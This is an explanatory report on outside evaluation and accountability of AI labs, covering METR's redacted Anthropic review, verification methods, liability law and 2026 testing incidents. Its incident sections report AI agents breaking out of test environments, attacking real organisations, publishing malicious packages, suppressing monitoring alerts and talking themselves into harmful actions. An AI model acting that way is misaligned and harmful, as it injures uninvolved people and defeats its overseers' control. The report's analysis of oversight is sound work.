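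Anyone can test Anthropic's released models and calculate an index from the results, but the unreleased models matter a great deal. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its system card for Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it included new models that the public could not yet use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old rate.

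Three of the internal models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. If Anthropic releases them, outsiders will be able to compare their scores with METR's account. That check would come months late, and it would work only if the released versions were close to the ones METR saw.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but says Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic also redacted a detailed description of the data METR had seen. According to thezvi, it redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further, such as a shortage of data or computing power.

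The bottlenecks may matter more than the estimate of 2 because they affect what happens next. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the following 12 months, but it admitted that its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its latest view. Without the analysis, readers can't tell whether METR changed its mind over trivial details or over something that could easily change it again.

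METR acknowledges that it did not achieve transparency about the evidence and that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. Readers therefore have to rely on METR for the facts and for a difficult judgement about what they mean.

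Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep its confidential information from speeding up rival developers. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would disclose commercially sensitive information and show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR had studied.

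This is a reasonable argument for some redactions. A list of the techniques that had doubled a company's pace would help rivals, and publishing it would seem inconsistent with Anthropic's call for a slowdown. But the argument doesn't show that every redaction was necessary, and nobody outside the two organisations can judge that. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had commercial reasons to care how the report read. It is hard to say whether it would have preferred to look faster or slower, since speed might attract investors but alarm governments.

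McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His agreement is useful because we would expect a company to object to conclusions it thought were wrong. But METR worked largely from data that Anthropic supplied, so his agreement isn't a second measurement. thezvi quotes METR as saying that the two Anthropic researchers it worked with most closely spent substantial time collecting data, doing analysis and giving feedback. Their help probably made the report better informed, but it also made it less independent of Anthropic's own view.

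Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. METR's report is good evidence that this gap can shrink a lot in 11 weeks. Everyone else still understands less than the evaluators do. thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let Congress read the full report without publishing it.

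### METR's approach to transparency

METR published its general approach to these assessments on 14 October 2026. METR accepts that a developer may redact information, and in return asks for the right to tell readers whether the developer redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

For the first November report, METR also made a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was removed, but METR says that the table and the notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

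Readers can use these statements to judge how much a weak published argument should count against a conclusion. If METR says that nothing important is missing, as it did about its report on the four companies, the published argument should be enough to support the conclusion, and a reader who finds it weak has good reason to doubt the conclusion. In November, a weak argument would have been much less reason for doubt, because METR had said that its best evidence was not in the published argument.

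METR has used a related method in its reviews of Anthropic's reports. Its review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 listed the public and non-public evidence separately (METR, 2026). The public evidence included the system card, outside research and METR's measurements of the model's time horizon. Readers can therefore consider what they would believe from the public evidence alone.

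In its review of the February risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very unlikely, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. METR based its agreement on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR then published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what changed when Anthropic revised its text.

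METR's embedded team has better terms than the November project did. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may also describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. This would have been useful in November, because the removal of most of the best evidence means something very different to readers if the evaluators object than if they agree it was necessary.

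### A threshold with no fixed line

The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerns a risk report Anthropic published in August. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

An early warning threshold is a level of capability at which a developer should start taking extra precautions, well before a model becomes dangerous. So both of METR's conclusions can be true. It is harder to see how anyone could establish whether a model had crossed the threshold.

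In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a true figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

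The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers the wrong impression because they would naturally picture something closer to 1.4. An evaluator who checked only the sentence's accuracy might have passed it.

A numerical threshold can still be vague about how to handle uncertainty. The table below applies four possible rules to METR's October estimate of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). These figures include models that finished training after 15 July, so the table illustrates the problem but doesn't show whether the July models crossed Anthropic's threshold.

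| The threshold of 2 counts as crossed when | Result |
|---|---|
| The best estimate is at least 2 | Not crossed |
| The best estimate rounds to 2 | Crossed |
| The evidence can't rule out 2 | Crossed |
| The evidence rules out anything below 2 | Not crossed |

A developer and its critic could apply different rules to the same figures and accuse each other of getting it wrong. For an early warning, the third rule makes the most sense, because a late warning is usually worse than a false alarm.

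"Twice as fast" also needs a baseline. METR's headline estimate compares Anthropic's present pace with its past pace. The August claim, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports it, compared the speed of Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI. These comparisons can give quite different results. Suppose the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed. Without AI, today's pace would be 1.2, so Anthropic would be moving about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI (2 divided by 1.2), even though its pace had doubled. If AI was already helping in the earlier period, the figure would be higher than 1.7.

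Thresholds defined in words are even harder to test than numbers. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the first report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company had apparently already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Someone could accept every figure in the report and still disagree because they don't consider a doubling dramatic, and more data wouldn't resolve that dispute.

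Outsiders could check a threshold that specified the index, the comparison period, the models to include and the rule for uncertainty. For instance, Anthropic could promise to treat the threshold as crossed once the 95% interval for AECI growth, relative to growth from March 2024 to October 2025, reaches 2. METR's October interval would meet that test.

Developers fairly object that a precise threshold can become a bad one. Models may run out of room to improve on the benchmarks in an index, or a company may find a way to keep the number down without slowing development. A threshold could still be used to determine when the company owes the public an explanation, and people could then argue about what to do next. McCandlish says Anthropic will publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stands against its safety policy.

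### Levels of assurance

Readers also need a quick way to tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one. Accountants already use different terms for a similar distinction. In a review, an accountant mostly asks questions and looks for odd-looking figures, and offers "limited assurance" that the accounts are sound. In a full audit, the accountant tests the records and offers "reasonable assurance", which is stronger but not a guarantee.

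Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The lowest involves an audit of a system over a limited period. At the highest, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

An assurance level describes how strong the checking was, not how safe the company is. A developer could get a very bad verdict at the highest level or a very good one at the lowest, but the good verdict would be much weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. METR had unusually deep access during its 11 weeks at Anthropic, but its work was far from the top of this scale because it ended on a fixed date, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and METR relied on Anthropic's staff to gather much of the data.

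A higher level wouldn't necessarily give the public more to check. An auditor could watch a company continuously for a year and publish only one page. Readers could then infer from the level how much the auditor could have discovered, but they would have to trust the auditor to assign the level honestly. Such trust is reasonable in finance partly because auditors can lose their licence or end up in court.

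The highest level is also difficult because an auditor who suspects deception can't rely on files, explanations or computers that the company controls. Cryptography and special hardware can remove some of the need to rely on them, and can also give readers something to check for themselves.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Suppose an evaluator tests the refund agent in March, and shops start using it in May. The evaluator can check whether the model has changed by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. Changing even one of the model's billions of weights produces a completely different fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find a second file with the same fingerprint, and the fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights.

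The evaluator calculates the fingerprint of the weights it tested and publishes it in the report. Later, someone calculates the fingerprint of the file on the company's servers and compares the two. If the fingerprints match, the files are identical.

The public can do the second step for a model that anyone can download. For most leading models, only the developer can access the file, so readers would have to trust the developer's fingerprint. Even if the developer reports it honestly, a match shows only that the right file exists, not that the servers use it to answer customers.

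The fingerprint should cover the agent's filters, standing instructions and permissions as well as its weights, because the developer could leave the model alone and remove the filter that holds large payments. But the fingerprint would then change with every small update. Compressing the weights to make the model cheaper to run also changes the fingerprint, even if the agent behaves almost exactly as before. A mismatch is therefore a reason to retest the agent, but it isn't evidence that the agent has become worse.

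Outsiders can instead send the same few hundred requests to the tested model and the public one, many times each, and check whether the answers follow the same pattern. A clear difference shows that something has changed. Similar answers are weaker evidence that the models are the same, because they could still differ on requests that nobody sent, and a dishonest developer could direct anyone it suspects of checking to the tested model.

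### Logs that reveal tampering

An evaluator who relies on a developer's logs needs to know that nobody edited them. Fingerprints can help with this too. Each new log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, which forms a chain. At the end of each day, the developer sends the latest fingerprint to several outsiders, who keep it.

If an employee later deletes Tuesday's duplicate payment, the fingerprint for Tuesday no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. The employee could recalculate the whole chain, but the result would differ from the copies the outsiders hold. Web browsers use public logs in a similar way to help catch forged website certificates.

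The company can also reveal one entry without revealing the rest if it instead combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results the same way until only one is left. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries takes only about 20 fingerprints. This lets an outsider spot-check the log by picking 20 entries at random, after the company has committed itself to the full log, and comparing them with bank records. If 10% of the entries are false, the outsider has an 88% chance of finding at least one of them.

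A chain of fingerprints protects only what somebody put in the log. If an agent switched off its own logging before making a payment, or an engineer entered a false amount, the chain would preserve the gap or the false amount. The daily fingerprints also have to start before the incident, because a company that builds the chain afterwards can put anything in it.

### Tests in secure hardware

Developers don't want to share their model's weights, and evaluators don't want to share test questions that the developer could then train on. Some modern processors offer a way to keep both private by running the evaluation in a sealed area, usually called a trusted execution environment, whose contents are encrypted so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read them.

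A test in such an environment could go like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test program and publish its fingerprint, along with the fingerprint of the model.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
3. The processor runs the program and releases only the score.
4. The processor signs a statement that links the score to the two fingerprints, using a secret key from the factory.
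5. Readers check the signature with a public key from the manufacturer.

Readers then know that a particular program produced the score by running a particular model on a genuine processor. A company could use the same process on the servers that handle customer requests to show that those servers had loaded the tested model, which a fingerprint alone doesn't show.

Readers have to trust the chip manufacturer and the hardware's protection against tampering. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail on server processors from Intel and AMD. They could read traffic between the processor and its memory using physical access to the machine and equipment costing less than $1,000. This let them extract secret keys, including the kind that Intel's processors use to sign these statements. This is a serious weakness here because the developer, whose honesty is in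 question, usually owns the machine or rents it from a close partner. Running the test in a building that neither side controls would help. Large models also run across many chips, and every link between them needs the same protection.

### Proofs that need no trusted machine

Cryptographers can remove the need to trust hardware by using a zero-knowledge proof, in which one side proves that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. For an AI model, those numbers are the weights.

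The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of model weights. The evaluator sends a refund request, and the developer runs the model on it. The developer's software then writes out the full calculation as a series of small equations and encodes them so that a single false step would spread errors through much of the encoded version. Checking a few random places therefore catches a false step almost every time. The developer turns the answers to those checks into a short proof that anyone can verify, often within seconds.

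The proof shows that the model the developer committed to gave this answer to this request. If the developer had used a safer model for the test, it could not have produced a valid proof, no matter how powerful its computers were.

The main obstacle is that producing a proof for a language model typically takes thousands of times as much computing as running the model. This might be acceptable for a few disputed answers from a small model, but it is far too much for a large agent that makes hundreds of tool calls on each task. The proof also covers only the model's calculation, so it can show that the model produced an instruction to pay $640 but not that the bank made the payment.

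A proof would take much less computation for a small calculation, such as METR's ratio of 1.9. Anthropic could commit to the benchmark scores of its unreleased models and prove that the published formula turns them into 1.9, without revealing any of them. Readers could then check METR's arithmetic, but to confirm that the scores were genuine, someone would also have to run the benchmarks in secure hardware or with outsiders present. Neither method would help with METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because that was a judgement about evidence that researchers interpreted differently even when they could see it.

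## Who is responsible after an outside evaluation

When Anthropic announced in September 2026 that evaluators from Accenture would work inside the company, it said that they "do not reduce our accountability, but help to make it more verifiable". In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company also accepted that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. A developer that accepts this would still be responsible if an outside team found no unapproved payments in 300 runs of the refund agent and, a month later, the agent sent $640 to a fraudster at each of 50 shops.

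Morally, Anthropic's statement holds. The developer built the agent, chose to sell it and earns money from it, and hiring a tester changes none of that. If the tester had warned about the fault, the developer would be more to blame, because it would have knowingly sold a faulty agent. The evaluator has a narrower duty to test with reasonable care and to be clear about what the result doesn't cover. A shop that let the agent spend without a limit is also partly responsible. Blaming the evaluator for a careless test doesn't make the developer less responsible, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among them.

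ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said a company should not release a product if it isn't confident the product is safe. His rule addresses only the danger after release, but several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened while developers and evaluators were still testing.

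### Relying on someone else's care

A clean report can make everyone less careful. The developer may cut back its own tests because it expects outsiders to catch what it misses. A shop may skip the trial run it had planned, and a regulator with few inspectors may send them elsewhere. Each decision is sensible on its own, but together they could leave the agent with less scrutiny than if nobody had hired an evaluator.

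Suppose a careful developer working alone would catch 80% of serious faults, so that 20% get through. Suppose instead that the developer, the evaluator and the shop all check the agent independently, but each does so less carefully because the others are checking too. If each catches half of the faults, 12.5% get through, but if each catches only 30%, about 34% do. The three checks together are better than the single careful one only if each catches more than about 42%.

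A developer that has never looked for a fault can plead ignorance, but once an outside evaluator has described the fault in a dated report, a decision to ignore it is much harder to defend to a judge, a journalist or the company's own staff.

Even the prospect of outside review can help a developer find problems. In August 2026, Anthropic was assembling test transcripts for METR when it noticed a set that its earlier search had missed. The set included a record of one of its models attacking a stranger's computer, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

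However, a company that fears written findings can commission narrower tests, or none. The reply therefore works best where the law also holds a company responsible for what it should have known, because the company then gains little by limiting or skipping tests.

### The breast implant case

European courts have had to decide what a certifier owes people harmed by a product it approved. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants by the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went out of business, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had certified PIP's quality system. EU law required such a certificate before a company could sell implants.

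TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered a check of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sought €40,000 from the certifier. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company wasn't using the approved silicone.

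The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the EU law questions in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* in February 2017. It held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the products or read the maker's business records. But if a certifier had evidence that a product might break the rules, it had to take every step needed to do its job. The court also held that certification exists to protect patients, but left it to each country's law to decide whether a negligent certifier must compensate them.

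Schmitt lost when her case returned to the German Federal Court of Justice that June. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found the same certifier negligent towards other women with PIP implants. The manufacturer's duty was never in doubt, and PIP's founder went to prison for fraud. The courts disagreed about how thoroughly a certifier must check to avoid sharing the blame.

EU lawmakers have settled part of that question for the future by requiring certifiers of medical devices to carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

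If courts treated AI evaluators in the same way, an evaluator's duty would grow with its access. An embedded team that reads incident logs and staff messages will see many more warning signs than a team that tests the refund agent through the public interface, and could be at fault for ignoring one. That is fair, but it could make evaluators reluctant to accept deep access unless the developer agrees to cover their legal costs, which would make them more dependent on the developer.

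The comparison is limited because EU law gave TÜV Rheinland a formal role in protecting patients, while METR and Apollo mostly work under private agreements with developers. That formal role helped the women argue that TÜV Rheinland owed them something. A shop that lost money after relying on a METR or Apollo report would find that harder to argue.

### Tests that reached real systems

Evaluations themselves caused harm in 2026, when Claude models broke into the systems of uninvolved organisations in four incidents. In all four, the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises built by the security company Irregular, in which a model searches a fictional computer network for hidden information. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the open internet.

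| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | Broke its own target by giving it a duplicate network address, then looked for another | Gained administrator access to a stranger's machine, collected passwords and viewed one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Couldn't reach a fictional company, and found a real one with the same name | Took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data |
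| Claude Mythos 5 | Saw instructions to install a software package that didn't exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour |
| Internal research model | Couldn't reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others | Broke into one application, then recognised that it was real and stopped |

One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company whose scanner installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5's package stole the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

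Most of the models showed some recognition that something was wrong. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI* reports that Opus 4.7 identified the system as real in all four runs, but in two of them concluded that the company must be part of the exercise. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the Opus 4.6 checkpoint tried to quit eight times after breaking its target, but the exercise gave it no way out. Whoever designed that exercise bears some responsibility for what the model did next.

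Anthropic's account of the cause changed over the summer. On 30 July, it pointed to a misconfiguration in its partner's environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* reports that Anthropic also said it was choosing remedies as if it were solely responsible. In a letter to Congress quoted by thezvi, Anthropic described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but it later walked the letter back.

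By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security practices*, 2026).

The later account is more convincing. A misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why the internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, while Opus 4.7 carried on.

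A misunderstanding between partners is also what people who worry about shared responsibility would expect. According to Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the machines were online until extra monitoring revealed it. Either company could have found out by trying to open a public website from one of the machines.

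The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that the affected organisations had not detected the intrusions, and that Anthropic had not yet contacted one of them when it published. Anthropic had stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and found the first three incidents the next day, roughly three months after the earliest of them. It had started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. Mondaq's analysis considers this the most troubling feature, because the party that caused the harm also held the main record of it and had no particular reason to read it.

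Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts. After the fourth incident was found, the company searched about 481 million. A filter flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. Anthropic found no other case of similar severity. Since the reviewer was another Claude model, METR's separate investigation is a useful check. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* gives the investigation's initial length as eight weeks.

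ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* names Irregular as the outside tester in incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a few specialists serve the whole industry, a mistake in one specialist's set-up can affect several developers.

UK AISI's case was different because the institute had given its agents internet access deliberately, not through a misunderstanding about the network setup. The agents went beyond their limits in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Because the institute chose to allow internet access, it shares responsibility with the developer whose model ignored the limits. It published an incident report on 4 August.

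OpenAI, the model developer, had set up the test itself. Its agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated environment, then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They also took over four accounts on four other online services, using one to relay traffic and another to store data. About a week passed before OpenAI traced the activity to its own testing, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

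OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls when proper safeguards are missing. It promised more isolated test environments and tighter controls on agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI didn't disclose until Reuters made it public, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

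### Realism against containment

The testers ran all of these tests without the public versions' safeguards because they wanted to know what the models could do. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic defended this practice by saying a model's safety testing comes before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". But the same uncertainty means testers don't know what it would take to contain the model.

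Realistic test environments make an agent harder to contain. A software engineering agent downloads packages from public registries and looks things up on other people's websites. Without them, it can't do the job properly and may notice that something is missing, but giving it access to the real ones means it can harm people outside the test.

The Mythos 5 incident shows that a half-convincing simulation can be worse than a fully convincing one or an obviously fake one. The model reasoned that publishing a malicious package on a real registry would be wrong. It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates and partly because a date in 2026 looked staged. Its instructions had also falsely stated that there was no internet access. The usual concern about evaluation awareness is that a model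 will behave too well during a test, but here a model did real damage while believing it was in one.

Telling a model that nothing is real is therefore itself a risk, because it removes the model's reason to hold back if the containment fails. A list of permitted targets would be safer, because it stays true even if the network is connected incorrectly. The instructions in these exercises set no limit on where the models could look.

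In August, Anthropic introduced rules requiring outside testers to use hardened test environments with no internet access, monitor runs continuously, and let the model look for holes in the environment under close human supervision before the test begins. Testers must also check whether each task is possible. That rule would have helped, because in three of the four incidents the model looked elsewhere after it couldn't reach its intended target. Anthropic also built a filter that detects escape attempts, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

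These measures limit what evaluators can learn, because the filter ends a run just when an evaluator would most like to see what the model does next. Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it repeated the Mythos 5 scenario in a safe simulation with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates that Anthropic called concerning. In every case, the model took the harmful action only after stating that its environment was simulated. Because the environment was in fact simulated, the result can't show what the model would have done if it had mistaken a real environment for a simulation.

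Testers can recover some realism without involving strangers. They can put a copy of the package registry inside the sealed network, where no outside machine can download from it, and check that no fictional company shares a name with a real one. For the few questions that need the live internet, they can run the sealed tests first, keep a person watching, and plan for the agent to break its limits. At UK AISI's rate, a team that runs 50 live tests should expect about four violations.

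When a test could harm outsiders, containment should take priority over gathering evidence. Evaluators can often get the missing evidence later from a better test, but the people behind those 15 systems had no say in whether to take the risk.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It doesn't require outside evaluators, although NPR describes it as recommending them. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which commits them to having qualified independent evaluators test such a model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed, or unless they searched early and found nobody suitable. Qualified evaluators are so scarce that developers could often use the second exception.

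The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Each deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. This perversely gives a developer that seldom reads its logs more time than one that reads them every day.

Compensation comes under a separate law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Three of its rules affect the value of an outside evaluation:

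- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, with protection for trade secrets. An evaluator's unpublished report could be part of that evidence.
- If the maker doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A report that describes the defect defeats that argument.

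Passing an evaluation doesn't exempt the maker from liability under the directive. The directive doesn't list evaluators among the liable parties, so a claim against one would depend on national law, as Schmitt's claim did.

But the directive would do little for most victims in this account. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or the loss of private data. A shop that loses $640 to a faulty refund has no claim under it. Hugging Face has none either, because it is a company and because the agents that attacked it were being tested, not sold as a product. Both would have to rely on contracts, ordinary negligence law or computer crime law. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security firm ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors may have to act if a victim files a criminal complaint. They would find it hard to prove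 intent if the company had not expected its model to act as it did.

Contracts may be the most practical tool for now. Mondaq's analysis advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers and evaluation vendors require notice when an incident in the vendor's systems reaches their own. Such a clause would probably not have helped most owners of the 15 systems that ran the Mythos 5 package, because they are unlikely to have had a contract with Anthropic's testing partner.

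California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Developers don't have to hire any, but they must disclose it if they don't. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that exaggerates what its evaluators checked could therefore break the law even though it had no duty to hire them.

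Some legislators have wanted to reward evaluation with legal protection. As introduced by California state senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, SB 813 offered developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a state-approved private body had certified their model. This would give developers a strong reason to submit to outside checks, but it would also repeat the problem from the PIP case in a worse form, because an injured person might be unable to recover anything from either the developer or the certifier.

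A certificate could instead count as evidence that the developer took care, which a claimant could rebut by showing that the developer knew of a fault or withheld information from the certifier. The developer would still benefit from an evaluation, but only if it was thorough.

AB 1405, from the same legislative session, proposed as introduced that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and follow conflict-of-interest rules, and that the public have a way to report auditors' misconduct. Such rules could make a certificate more trustworthy, although certifying pollution auditors in Gujarat did not ensure that their reports were accurate.

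The White House accord of September 2026 commits six companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can sue a company just for ignoring it, but a company that advertises its compliance and doesn't comply could face a claim for deceiving customers. OpenAI has linked its November agreements with outside assessors to the accord, according to ITPro, which gives outsiders a public statement to hold the company to.

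Congress could replace much of this. One proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which thezvi describes as a variation on that bill, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft, which later leaked, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner on AI policy, objected that it would also have made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Dario Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. If a federal law removed state rules without replacing them, accountability would depend mostly on developers' promises.

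### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He relied on two laws that are not specific to AI. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers a community or a considerable number of people.

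Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the escape while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight.

Much of the support for this comes from OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents are self-reported and are not 80 confirmed attacks. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the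 company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and OpenAI's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

This is the strongest recent example of findings making the consequences of neglect more serious, but it also shows a danger. If every honest disclosure is used as evidence against a company, its lawyers may advise it to investigate and publish less. Courts can reduce that incentive by penalising concealment more heavily than the incident itself. Bonta partly relies on this idea when he argues that the true extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent.

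OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The incidents at Anthropic support the claim that other labs face the same challenge, but this is weaker as a defence, because a whole industry can be careless at once. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a well-known American case from 1932, a court held the owner of two tugboats liable for not equipping them with working radios that would have warned of a storm, although most tugboat owners didn't supply them either.

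The fines are unlikely to worry OpenAI much. California seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by both entities, the total would be $400,000. A court could count far more violations, for instance by counting the people OpenAI misled. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The suit may matter more for the evidence it uncovers. Bonta's office had already subpoenaed OpenAI before suing, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A lawsuit also lets the state question employees under oath. OpenAI can't choose the questioner, limit the interviews to people it has approved or stop them because it dislikes the findings, although a judge may keep some of the evidence secret.

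No court has yet ruled on any of the claims. If California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it ignored the order. The evaluators working inside OpenAI can only recommend a change.

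## The Anthropic and Accenture partnership

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called for evaluators to work inside AI companies, Anthropic named Accenture as its first such evaluator. Accenture is a consulting firm with about 799,000 staff, roughly 9,000 clients and yearly revenue of around $70 billion. It helps companies install Claude, so it knows a lot about how they use it, but it also stands to gain when Claude sells well.

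### What the companies announced

Faculty, an AI company that Accenture acquired, leads the work. Anthropic says the work covers evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. It says embedded evaluators can watch a model develop in training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. But it says "many of the details about how it will operate are still being worked out".

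The arrangement isn't exclusive. According to the announcement, as quoted by ITPro, Anthropic will use other evaluators and Accenture will work with other developers "in similar capacities". This could make results easier to compare, because one team could run the same tests on several companies' models. But problems that team tends to miss could then go unnoticed at all of those companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, AFP reports.

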